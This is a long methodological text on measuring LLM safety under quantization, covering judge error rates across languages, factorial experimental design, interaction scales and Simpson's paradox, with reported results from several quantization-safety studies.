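Suppose 4-bit quantization raises harmful compliance from 20% to 30% in each of two languages, A and B. The judge's specificity is 0.98 in both, but its sensitivity is 0.95 in A and 0.70 in B.

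| | True rate | Observed in A | Observed in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model | 20% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| 4-bit model | 30% | 29.9% | 22.4% |
| Rise | 10 pp | 9.3 pp | 6.8 pp |

An analyst would measure 2.5 pp less damage from quantization in language B, although the true damage is the same in both languages. This apparent interaction between bit-width and language comes entirely from the judge. Language B also looks safer before quantization, so a team might concentrate its repairs on language A. Collecting more replies would only make the estimate of the false 2.5 pp difference more precise.

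Rearranging the formula shows that the observed rise equals the true rise multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity known as Youden's J, which is 0.93 in language A and 0.68 in language B. When J is positive and the judge's accuracy depends only on the language, the judge's errors can shrink the measured effect of quantization but cannot create an effect where none exists or reverse its sign.

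Those protections disappear if the judge's accuracy also depends on the build. Suppose its sensitivity were 0.95 on the original model's replies and 0.70 on the 4-bit model's, perhaps because damaged replies are harder to read. A true rise from 20% to 25% would then appear as a fall from 20.6% to 19.0%. Fiedler found a similar reversal on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 pp more of them correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 pp lower. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. This was an extreme case, and the task was not a safety test. In mathematics, where the same judge had a J of 0.40 and 0.52, it scored Gemma 4.6 pp lower although the two models were practically tied.

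### Human checks of judges in ten languages

Sensitivity and specificity can't be calculated from the judge's labels alone, so people have to label some of the replies. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a large comparison of judge and human labels by government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from several countries and the European Union. They gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 translated prompts in ten languages, used a third model to judge the replies, and had human annotators review its labels. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of evaluations in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, they disagreed on 5% or less. The most common cause of disagreement was replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, which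 the judge often accepted.

Some gap between the best and worst languages would appear by chance. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) estimates that if a system's true error rate were exactly 10% in each of ten languages, the average measured gap would still be 9.2 percentage points with 100 test cases per language and 4.6 with 400. Vij and colleagues found a gap of about 14 percentage points or more, and most languages had several hundred replies, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

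The formula requires the direction of the judge's errors, which a disagreement rate does not show. The Japanese team published the full counts for one set of 400 prompts. For one model, the annotators found 81 unacceptable replies, and the judge caught 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. It raised no false alarms for either. The judge therefore agreed with people about acceptability on 93% of the 800 replies while missing more than half of the harmful ones. The difference between the two models' harmful rates was 12.8 pp by the annotators' labels but 7.5 pp by the judge's.

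These counts are good evidence that a judge with high overall agreement can miss much of the harm, but weaker evidence that the Japanese language was the cause. Some models often replied in English to Japanese prompts, and 62% of the outputs in this test were in English. Each institute also annotated its own one to three languages, so the strictness of the annotators varied along with the language. In one French example, the French and English annotators reached different verdicts on replies with similar content. The Japanese annotators could also see the judge's labels, which may have biased their own labels toward the judge's. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the replies, but those mismatches are between verdicts on different replies, while the counts here compare a judge and a person reading the same reply.

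The size of the problem can vary greatly between languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tests Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a model that flags unsafe requests, on hateful statements that contain no slurs or open insults. The model missed 8.6% of them in English and 63.4% in Arabic, although it wrongly flagged similar shares of harmless statements, 26.2% and 28.7%. Its J was therefore about 0.65 in English and 0.08 in Arabic. At these error rates, a true rise of 10 pp would appear as 6.5 pp in English and less than 1 pp in Arabic. A judge of ordinary refusals would probably do better, because these cases were deliberately difficult and Qwen3Guard's developers did not design it to moderate hate speech.

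In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges' agreement with people was typically above 85% but lower and more variable in Igbo. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used question-and-answer pairs with the same content in every language, so differences in the replies could not explain differences in the verdicts. Judges were still inconsistent, especially in languages with little training text, and neither larger judges nor multilingual training improved consistency.

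Accuracy is not always lower in languages other than English. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial safety filter that caught 88.6% of harmful English texts and at least that share in Ukrainian and in mixtures of Ukrainian and Russian. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), agreement between the judge and people, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. A team therefore can't assume that the judge is less accurate in every language other than English and correct for that. It has to measure the judge's accuracy in the languages it is studying.

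### Correcting the judge's errors

If the error rates are known, solving the formula for p gives the true rate:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For language B above, this turns 15.6% and 22.4% back into 20% and 30%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates from a sample that both people and the judge have labeled and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the final interval.

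The correction can make the estimate worse if the human-labeled sample does not match the cells. If a team pools its human labels from both languages and uses the average sensitivity, 0.825, for each, the corrected rises are about 11.6 pp in language A and 8.4 pp in language B, and the false interaction grows from 2.5 pp to about 3 pp. Fiedler found a larger error of this kind when using one model's error rates to correct both models' biology scores, which moved the estimated difference from −12.7 pp to −33.0 pp, further from the true +4.8 pp. A method that started from human labels of each model's own answers got the direction right but overestimated the difference, at about +15 pp.

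The human sample should therefore cover every language, and preferably both the original and the modified builds. It also has to be fairly large. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* estimates that detecting one language with a 20% error rate when the others have 10% takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a 15% rate takes about 800. To measure sensitivity, those cases must all be harmful replies, which are scarce when a model refuses most requests.

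Rewriting the judge's instructions and adding a second judge are simpler measures, but they help less. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges altered definitions of safety and found that they mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used two judges to label the same replies. Telling models to answer in the language of a web page instead of English raised the share of harmful answers by 7.1 pp according to GPT-4o and by 5.4 pp according to GPT-5.5. Both judges also found increases in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo and a decrease in Swahili. This agreement makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one judge, but two judges from the same company may well share a weakness in Igbo.

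### Checking every pair of factors

Before comparing averages, an experimenter can look for confounding by making a table for each pair of factors and counting the runs in each cell. Five factors make ten tables. For Zhang's supplementary experiment, three of the tables fit side by side and count the prompts that each judge used.

| Judge | Atomic | Holistic | Identity | Neutral | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
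| Sonnet | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each judge has the same number in the identity and neutral columns, so differences between judges do not bias the average effect of giving the judge an identity. The zeros in the other columns show where comparisons are confounded. GLM-5 used only v3, and no other judge used it, so comparing GLM-5 with the other judges also compares v3 with the other wordings. Sonnet and MiniMax used the same wordings but never the same structure, so comparing them also compares structures.

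Lopsided cells cause a milder form of the same problem. In this invented example, a team has tested mostly the 16-bit model in English and mostly the 4-bit model in Korean:

| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model | 900 replies | 100 replies |
| 4-bit model | 100 replies | 900 replies |

Suppose both models fulfil 10% of harmful requests in English and 30% in Korean, so quantization has no effect. Pooling the languages gives 12% for the 16-bit model and 28% for the 4-bit model, so quantization falsely appears to raise the rate by 16 percentage points. Comparing the models within each language and then averaging the two differences gives the correct answer, zero. This estimate depends heavily on the two cells with only 100 replies, so it is less precise than one from a study with 500 replies in each cell. If either small cell were empty, the models could not be compared in that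 language.

The team should count the valid labels it obtained, not the runs it planned. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, reports that up to 70% of judgments on unsafe prompts in those languages failed or were blocked during the selection of a judge. An experiment planned with equal cells could therefore lose most of its data in the languages of interest, and the remaining replies might be the milder ones. Zhang lost 4.6% of Sonnet's judgments to malformed output, but the share ranged only from 3.6% to 5.4% across prompts, so the losses probably did little to favor any prompt.

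Researchers who work with observational data call the need for filled cells *positivity*. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* explains that they can test it by looking for groups in which nobody had a given exposure. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes unavoidable gaps, such as hysterectomies among people born without a uterus, from gaps that arise by chance. The full-precision model with calibration data is an unavoidable gap, but the team can fill the other gap by running the missing 4-bit test in Korean. If it lacks the resources, it can still compare the two bit-widths in English, but the result will apply only to English.

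The tables should also include conditions that nobody meant to study, such as the program that ran the model, the limit on reply length, the date and the annotator. In the exercise by Vij and colleagues, a table of annotators against languages would have been mostly zeros. Even a complete set of tables can miss some problems. Every pair of factors can be balanced while one factor still varies with a particular combination of two others, which fractional designs do on purpose. Counts also don't reveal a judge's errors. In the example of languages A and B, the false interaction would remain even if every cell held the same number of replies.

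## Full factorial designs and the meaning of an interaction

A full factorial design tests every combination of the factors' levels, ideally the same number of times each. With k two-level factors, there are 2ᵏ combinations, or cells. In the invented three-factor example below, a team quantizes a model to 8 or 4 bits, calibrates it with generic text or with text that includes safety dialogues (harmful requests followed by refusals), and tests it in English and Korean. The percentages are harmful-compliance rates.

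| Language | Calibration data | 8-bit | 4-bit | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Generic | 4% | 8% | 4 pp |
| English | With safety dialogues | 4% | 5% | 1 pp |
| Korean | Generic | 12% | 28% | 16 pp |
| Korean | With safety dialogues | 12% | 17% | 5 pp |

The last column lists four *simple effects* of bit-width. A simple effect is the change in the outcome when one factor changes and the others stay at stated levels. The main effect of bit-width is the average of the four, 6.5 pp. The simple effects range from 1 to 16 pp, so the main effect doesn't show how much the effect of bit-width varies with the levels of the other factors.

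### Signs and contrasts

Statisticians usually code the two levels of a factor as −1 and +1. Here −1 stands for 8 bits, generic text and English, and +1 for 4 bits, safety dialogues and Korean. Each interaction also gets a column, the product of its factors' columns. In the first row below, A and B are both −1, so AB is +1.

| A: bits | B: calibration | C: language | AB | AC | BC | ABC | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
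| − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 4% |
| + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 8% |
| − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 4% |
| + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 5% |
| − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 12% |
| + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 28% |
| − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 12% |
| + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 17% |

A *contrast* is the sum of the rates after each has taken the sign in a given column. Pashley and Bind (2021), in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*, define every effect, whether a main effect or an interaction, by one formula:

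effect = contrast / 2ᵏ⁻¹.

With three factors the divisor is 4, because each column has four plus signs and four minus signs. The effect is therefore the average of the "plus" cells minus the average of the "minus" cells. For bit-width and for its interaction with language, this gives

A = (−4 + 8 − 4 + 5 − 12 + 28 − 12 + 17) / 4 = +6.5

AC = (4 − 8 + 4 − 5 − 12 + 28 − 12 + 17) / 4 = +4.

The other columns work in the same way.

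| Effect | Size | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| A | +6.5 pp | Average rise from 8 to 4 bits |
| B | −3.5 pp | Average change from adding safety dialogues |
| C | +12 pp | Average rise from English to Korean |
| AB | −3.5 pp | The 4-bit rise is 10 pp with generic text and 3 pp with safety dialogues |
| AC | +4 pp | The 4-bit rise is 2.5 pp in English and 10.5 pp in Korean |
| BC | −2 pp | Safety dialogues lower the rate by 1.5 pp in English and 5.5 pp in Korean |
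| ABC | −2 pp | Safety dialogues shrink the 4-bit rise by 3 pp in English and 11 pp in Korean |

The same information fits in a linear model:

rate = 11.25 + 3.25A − 1.75B + 6C − 1.75AB + 2AC − BC − ABC.

The constant, 11.25, is the average of the eight cells. Each coefficient is half the corresponding effect, because going from −1 to +1 is a step of two units. For the 4-bit model with generic text in Korean, A is +1, B is −1 and C is +1, and the terms add up to 28. An equation with only the constant and the main effects would give 22.25% for that cell, and 0.25% for the 8-bit English model with safety dialogues, which actually fulfils 4% of harmful requests.

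The full model has eight coefficients, so it reproduces all eight rates exactly and leaves nothing from which to estimate random error. That estimate has to come from repeated runs within the cells.

### What changing one factor at a time would conclude

Suppose the team had started from the 8-bit model calibrated on generic text and tested in English, and had changed one factor at a time. It would have measured how often the model fulfils harmful requests in four cells: 4% at the baseline, 8% at 4 bits, 4% with safety dialogues and 12% in Korean. It would have concluded that the calibration data make no difference, and that a 4-bit model in Korean should fulfil 4 + 4 + 8 = 16% of harmful requests, when the true figure is 28%.

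The conclusion about calibration data is the more serious mistake. Safety dialogues have no effect at 8 bits, where the team tested them, but at 4 bits in Korean they lower the rate from 28% to 17%. A team that dropped them as useless would lose most of the available protection in the cell where it is most needed.

Testing one more cell, with all three factors changed, might not reveal the problem. The team would expect 16% and find 17%, which would wrongly suggest that the effects add up. The numbers are close only because the extra harm from combining 4 bits with Korean and the protection from the safety dialogues happen to nearly cancel.

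The conclusions also depend on the team's baseline. Starting from 4 bits, generic text and Korean, changing the bit-width would lower the rate by 16 pp, changing the calibration data by 11 pp and changing the language by 20 pp. Adding the effects of bit-width and language would give a predicted rate of −8% for the 8-bit model in English.

Regression software can lead an analyst to the same mistake even when the data come from all eight cells. Many analysts code the levels as 0 and 1, which turns the model into

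rate = 4 + 4A + 0B + 8C − 3AB + 12AC + 0BC − 8ABC.

This equation also reproduces all eight rates. But *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (Zhao and Ding, 2021) shows that a factor's coefficient in such an equation is its simple effect with the other factors at level 0. The zero in front of B therefore means only that safety dialogues make no difference to the 8-bit model in English. Reading it as a main effect would repeat the error of the one-at-a-time study.

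In *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, Rocke (2026) fits a model to an industrial example, coding the factor levels as 0 and 1. The coefficient of temperature is 12, but combining it with the interaction coefficients gives a main effect of 23. Rocke recommends coding the levels as −1 and +1 for most purposes, although 0 and 1 make it easier to read off changes from a baseline.

### Two conventions for the size of an interaction

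The 4-bit rise in the example is 2.5 pp in English and 10.5 pp in Korean. Some authors would report the interaction as 8 pp, the full difference between the two rises. Others would report half of that, 4 pp, which is what the contrast formula gives. Both conventions are common, so a published interaction is hard to interpret without its formula. For example, the +29 pp interaction between supervised replay and distillation in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral model is a full difference, and would be +14.5 pp by the contrast formula.

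The factor of one half comes from Yates. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026), a review of the history of these designs, lists his two reasons for it. It gives main effects and interactions the same standard error, and it lets an analyst recover any simple effect by adding and subtracting them. In the example, the 4-bit rise with generic text in Korean is A − AB + AC − ABC = 6.5 + 3.5 + 4 + 2 = 16 pp.

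The conventions differ more as the number of factors grows. For a three-way interaction, the full difference is four times the value from the contrast formula, so ABC is −8 pp rather than −2 pp. The interaction coefficients in the 0/1 model above are full differences, but each two-way coefficient applies only when the third factor is at level 0. For example, the AC coefficient of 12 is the difference between a 16 pp rise and a 4 pp rise, both with generic text.

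Neither convention makes an interaction easier to detect, because halving the estimate also halves its standard error. But the convention does affect how many runs a team must plan for an interaction of a given size. A full difference has four times the variance of a main effect, so detecting one of 5 pp takes four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size. Under the half convention, a 5 pp interaction needs no more runs than a 5 pp main effect, but it means the simple effects differ by 10 pp. A team should therefore decide what difference between simple effects would matter in practice, then convert it to the convention in use.

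*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition. It tested prompts that combined an output format, a persona and urgent wording, and it defines the three-way interaction as the actual result minus the result expected from adding the three separate effects to the baseline. This residual combines the three-way interaction with all the two-way ones. The largest residual in the paper, −12.2 pp in the share of programming problems solved, could therefore come mostly from one pair of instructions. A residual can also be small when the interactions are large, because they can cancel out. In the invented example, the residual is 17 − 16 = +1 pp, which is the sum of −3, +12, 0 and −8 from the 0/1 model.

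### Why a factorial design needs fewer runs

A factorial design needs fewer runs than one-at-a-time testing to estimate main effects with the same precision, because it uses every run to estimate each effect.

Let s² be the variance of a single run, which here is one scored reply, and let N be the total number of runs. In a balanced factorial, each level of a factor has N/2 runs, so the average at each level has variance 2s²/N. The variance of a difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances. A main effect therefore has variance

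4s²/N,

however many factors there are.

One-at-a-time testing of k factors uses k + 1 cells, one for the baseline and one for each change. If each has N/(k + 1) runs, the difference between a changed cell and the baseline has variance

2(k + 1)s²/N.

Dividing this variance by the factorial design's 4s²/N gives (k + 1)/2, which is 3 for five factors, so one-at-a-time testing would need three times as many runs for the same precision. Suppose a team collects 960 replies and harmful compliance is around 15%, which makes s² about 0.13. The standard error would be about 2.3 percentage points for a main effect in the factorial design and about 4.0 for a one-at-a-time effect.

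Equal allocation puts one-at-a-time testing at a slight disadvantage, because every comparison uses the baseline, which should therefore get more of the runs. With the best split, the variance falls to (1 + √k)²s²/N, and the ratio for five factors drops from 3 to about 2.6.

The formulas account for the number of replies but not the work of building models. When the five factors include bit-width, calibration data and model size, a factorial design needs eight builds, while one-at-a-time testing needs four. The formulas also assume that runs are independent, but replies from the same build or to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Collecting more replies does not average out the quirks of a single build.

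A more basic objection is that the two designs estimate different things when factors interact. One-at-a-time testing estimates a simple effect at the baseline, while the factorial design is efficient only for the main effect. Without assumptions about interactions, an analyst can estimate the simple effect from a full factorial only by comparing two cells with N/2ᵏ runs each, which gives a variance of 2ᵏ⁺¹s²/N. For five factors that is 64s²/N, more than five times the 12s²/N of one-at-a-time testing.

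The statistician Jerzy Neyman made this objection in 1935. According to Walwyn and colleagues, he argued that experimenters want simple effects, that factorial experiments have little power to detect them, and that an interaction could go unnoticed while making the main effects misleading. Yates replied that nobody had claimed the two kinds of effect were identical, and that only a factorial experiment can measure interactions at all. He also expected experimenters to identify interactions over a series of experiments rather than from a single one.

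Which of them is right depends on what the team needs to know. If it will deploy one configuration and wants to know the effect of one change to it, Neyman's point holds, and most of the runs should go to that configuration with and without the change. If it wants to know which of five changes tends to damage safety, or hasn't yet chosen a configuration, the factorial is much better. In the eight-cell example, a one-at-a-time study would have measured the baseline precisely but never tested the model at 4 bits in Korean.

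An intermediate approach in medicine is to assume that there is no interaction. In the ISIS-2 trial, 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks received aspirin, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, both or neither. Without an interaction, each drug has the same effect whether or not the patient also takes the other, so the researchers could use all the patients to estimate what each drug does alone. The effects did appear to be additive. A safety team that made this assumption in the invented example would report that 4-bit quantization adds 6.5 pp to the English baseline, when it really adds 4. Walwyn and colleagues cite work showing that testing for an interaction first, then dropping it if it isn't significant, can produce too many false positives, and biased estimates even when no interaction exists.

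### When a main effect misleads

A main effect is a correct average of the simple effects, but it may match none of them. In the eight-cell example, safety dialogues have a main effect of −3.5 pp and simple effects of 0, −3, 0 and −11 pp. Here the average at least has the right direction. If the simple effects have opposite signs, the average has the wrong sign for some cells, and it can be close to zero even when the factor matters in every cell. The two models that Kaya found to shift at 4 bits moved by +6.2 and −10.3 pp. These results come from different tests, but averaging them anyway gives about −2 pp, which would suggest a slightly beneficial change and be wrong for both models.

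Walwyn and colleagues illustrate the problem with a trial of text messages for people trying to stop smoking. Some messages aimed to improve people's capability to quit, and others their opportunity. A month later, the abstinence rate was 41% among people who had received neither kind, 43% among those who had received either kind alone, and 31% among those who had received both. Capability messages raised abstinence by 2 points on their own but lowered it by 12 points when added to opportunity messages.

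The main effect of the capability messages was a fall of about 5 points, which was not statistically significant, and the result for opportunity messages was similar. Someone who looked only at main effects might have dismissed both kinds as ineffective. But the interaction was significant (p = 0.019), and sending no messages or just one kind did clearly better than sending both. The evidence for a real change of sign is weak because the 2-point rise could easily be due to chance. The data are equally consistent with messages that have no effect alone and do harm together. Walwyn and colleagues also simplified the trial, which had a third kind of message. Of the trial's 1,571 participants, 261 provided no outcome.

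Even without a change of sign, the standard main effect may not match the way people use a model, because it weights English and Korean equally. Zhao and Ding define a more general main effect, in which the experimenter chooses the weights. If 90% of harmful requests to the invented model are in English and 10% are in Korean, the average 4-bit rise is 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 10.5 = 3.3 pp, about half of the standard 6.5 pp. The weights matter more when the interaction is larger, and with no interaction every choice of weights would give the same main effect. Here, moving the Korean share from 50% to 10% changes the main effect by −0.4 times the full difference of 8 pp between the Korean and English rises, or −3.2 pp.

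### Percentage points and log-odds

Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. Suppose that quantization lowers a model's refusal rate from 95% to 90% in English and from 60% to 45% in Korean. In percentage points, the drop is three times as large in Korean. But the drop is larger in English on another common scale, the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of refusals to non-refusals.

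| Language | Before | After | Loss in percentage points | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 90% | 5 | 0.75 |
| Korean | 60% | 45% | 15 | 0.61 |

The odds of refusal fall from 19:1 to 9:1 in English, a factor of about 2.1, and from 1.5:1 to about 0.8:1 in Korean, a factor of about 1.8. Both columns are correct, but quantization looks worse for Korean in percentage points and worse for English in log-odds.

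The choice of statistical model determines what an interaction term measures. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction* explains that the term measures a departure from effects that add in a linear model of probabilities, and from effects that multiply the odds in a logistic model.

*Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) points out that an analyst can use a logistic model to test whether effects add, but must recombine the model's estimates after fitting it.

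Percentage points are the right scale for measuring how much harm results. If the model receives 10,000 harmful requests in each language, quantization causes 500 more non-refusals in English and 1,500 more in Korean. A team deciding where to spend its repair budget should compare these counts.

Log-odds are more useful for judging whether quantization weakens refusal about equally in two languages that started from different rates. A rate cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so the same underlying disturbance tends to move it less near either end. Log-odds have no such limits, so they often predict untested combinations better. In the eight-cell example, adding the separate effects of 4 bits and Korean predicts a rate of 22% in log-odds and 16% in percentage points. The true rate is 28%, so using log-odds reduces the prediction error from 12 points to 6.

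Log-odds can also exaggerate trivial changes. A rise in harmful compliance from 0.1% to 0.2% is a change of 0.69, nearly as large as the English loss above, but it means only one more harmful reply per thousand requests. Plain ratios also depend on whether the analyst counts refusals or non-refusals, while the size of a log-odds change is the same either way. English looks worse by the non-refusal rate, which doubles in English and rises by only 38% in Korean, but Korean looks worse by the refusal rate, which falls by 5% in English and by 25% in Korean.

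*Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction *removable* if some change of scale makes the effects additive. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated data points in which two causes have additive effects on a logarithmic scale. The interaction was significant in a regression on the outcome itself but not in a regression on its logarithm (p = 0.57). The interaction in the refusal example is also removable, since some scale would make the two losses equal.

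An interaction whose simple effects have opposite signs remains on log-odds, or any other scale that keeps the rates in order, because such a scale cannot turn a rise into a fall. If quantization makes one model safer and another less safe, and both changes are real, the interaction is therefore present on all of these scales. For other interactions, a team should choose the scale that fits its question before it sees the results, and publish the rate in every cell so that readers can calculate the effects on another scale. *Interpretation of interaction* warns against choosing a hard-to-understand scale merely because it makes an interaction disappear.

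## Interactions measured in modified models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 crossed a change to a language model with a second factor and published enough rates to calculate the interaction. Large interactions are common, and some reverse the sign of an effect. But crossing two factors separates only the effects of those two, and in nearly all of these studies something else changed along with them.

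### Bit-width and sampling temperature

A language model picks each token at random from its likely candidates, and the *sampling temperature* sets how random the pick is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. Companies often compress a model and raise its temperature together, so Prasad and Pal tested whether the two changes make each other worse. They ran nine models at three precisions and six temperatures from 0 to 1, and got results for 161 of the 162 combinations. Six judge models labeled about 2,000 replies per combination.

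SmolLM3-3B was the clearest exception to the finding that 4-bit builds are usually safe. It was the least safe model to begin with, and its harmful-compliance rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. A Compound Degradation Index measured the interaction between quantization and temperature. The index is negative when the two together do less damage than their separate effects would suggest. It ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, so the two changes did not generally amplify each other.

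The design cannot separate the effect of bit-width from that of the quantization method, because the 8-bit builds used GPTQ and the 4-bit builds used AWQ. If AWQ damages safety less than GPTQ does, part of the reassuring 4-bit result comes from the choice of AWQ. Including a 4-bit GPTQ build of each model would have added 54 cells and shown both the effect of bit-width within GPTQ and the effect of the method at 4 bits.

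Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, kept the quantization method fixed. They used GPTQ at 8 and 4 bits on five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 450 harmful medical requests. At 4 bits, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 37.3% to 30.7% and that of Meditron-7B, a medical model, fell from 10.2% to 7.3%, while Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often. The paper reports these changes relative to the starting rate, and on that measure Meditron lost more than Qwen (28.3% against 17.8%). In percentage points, Qwen lost more (6.6 against 2.9). The evidence for an interaction between model and bit-width is moderate, because Qwen's drop has a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 450 requests, and a keyword search rather than a judge identified the refusals.

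*Q-resafe* tested the original Llama-2-7B with ordinary sampling, where it fulfilled 0.3% of harmful requests, and the 4-bit AWQ build under an attack that makes sampling more random, where it fulfilled 42.4%. The original fulfilled 29.8% under the same attack, so quantization added 12.6 percentage points under that sampling, not the full 42.1. *Q-resafe* gives no result for the AWQ build with ordinary sampling, so readers cannot calculate the interaction between quantization and sampling.

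Temperature may affect which requests a model fulfils more than how many it fulfils. Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53% at temperature 1, even where average harmful compliance changed little. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports the same pattern in separate tests of four models on 876 prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with inconsistent decisions rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Yet average compliance across the four models was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, possibly because the replies were less coherent.

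The effect of temperature also depends on the model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The higher temperature always made Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no visible effect on Mistral-based ones.

### Model and quantization method

The reversal Kharinaev and colleagues found between Llama and Mistral is one of the clearest interactions in this literature. The table shows the share of safe replies to their 1,067 harder questions after 4-bit quantization.

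| Model | AWQ | QUIK | QUIK minus AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.5% | 93.3% | +3.8 pp |
| Mistral-7B | 83.1% | 76.4% | −6.8 pp |

The full difference between the two models is 10.5 pp, with a standard error of about 2 pp if the replies are independent. Because the sign changes, no change of scale can remove this interaction. Its cause is harder to identify because Llama had safety training and Mistral had none, so the two differ in more than their architecture. Each cell also contains only one build, and another QUIK build of Mistral might have done better.

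In the same study, going from 4 to 2 bits with the QUIP# method lowered Llama's safety by only 0.2 pp but Mistral's by 9.4 pp. However, human raters marked 90.6% of the original Llama model's replies safe and 78.8% of the 2-bit build's. Nearly half of that drop came from gibberish and repeated text, which the raters counted as errors instead of unsafe replies.

Kadadekar compared more formats on six models from four families. Names beginning with Q are GGUF formats, and the number after the Q is roughly the bit-width.

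| Format | Builds compared with a baseline | Largest change in judged refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 pp |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 pp |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 pp |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 pp |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 pp |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 pp |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 pp |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 pp |

The worst 4-bit AWQ build changed more than three times as much as the worst 2-bit GGUF build, so bit-width alone is a poor guide to the damage. Kaya's results support this, since the Q4_K_M builds did not shift either of the two models that other 4-bit builds had shifted. But the formats differ in more than their rounding scheme. Q4_K_M uses 5 bits per weight by Kaya's count. GGUF builds also usually run in different software from AWQ and GPTQ builds, so the differences Kadadekar found between methods may partly reflect the software.

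Each figure in the table is also a maximum, taken from the most affected model, so it shows a format's worst measured effect rather than its effect on a typical model. Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after further safety checks, even though its refusal rate was stable.

### Simpson's paradox and missing cells

Kadadekar mainly asked whether a developer could use quality scores to decide which quantized builds need a safety test. If quality and safety fell together, a build that produced good text would probably be safe. Kadadekar paired each quality metric with each safety metric, for 36 pairs, and calculated each pair's correlation across each model's builds. In every pair, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. For example, BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, correlated positively with refusal in three models and negatively in the other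 three.

Kadadekar calls this an instance of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a comparison goes one way in every subgroup and the opposite way when the subgroups are pooled. In the invented example below, a team tested two quantization methods on a robust model and a fragile one. Each cell shows the harmful-compliance rate and the number of replies.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust model | 5% of 200 | 8% of 800 |
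| Fragile model | 30% of 800 | 35% of 200 |
| Both models pooled | 25% of 1,000 | 13.4% of 1,000 |

Method A is safer on both models but looks almost twice as harmful as B in the pooled row, because the team tested it mainly on the fragile model. With 500 replies in every cell, the pooled rates would be 17.5% for A and 21.5% for B.

Kadadekar's result is a different problem because the correlations differ between models, not just from the pooled figure. This is an interaction, so a perfectly balanced set of builds would not remove it. The split in signs does not establish that quality and safety are really related in opposite directions in different models. If they were unrelated in every model, each correlation would be positive or negative by chance, and all six would have the same sign only 1 time in 32, so a split would be the usual result. Each correlation also comes from at most nine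 builds. Quality scores are a poor substitute for a safety test whether the relationship reverses between models or does not exist.

Kadadekar's set of builds is nearly balanced, covering 51 of the 54 possible combinations of six models and nine formats, counting the 16-bit original as a format. One AWQ build is missing, probably that of phi-2. The other two missing builds seem to be the 16-bit versions of the two 7-billion-parameter models, judging by the sample counts in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), which describes the same 51 builds. Where there was no 16-bit version, Kadadekar used the highest available precision as the baseline, so the changes for these two models are measured from an 8-bit build. This probably matters little, because the other 8-bit builds changed only slightly. Banterhearts also lists separate batches of quality data for the small and large models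 and for the GGUF and other formats, so any drift between batches would look like an effect of size or format.

Even one empty cell can distort an average. Kadadekar lists the builds whose refusal rate fell sharply while quality held steady. For the 4-bit builds on that list, the changes in refusal are:

| Model | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −61.8 pp | −68.2 pp |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −22.7 pp | −20.9 pp |
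| Mistral-7B | −15.9 pp | −12.3 pp |
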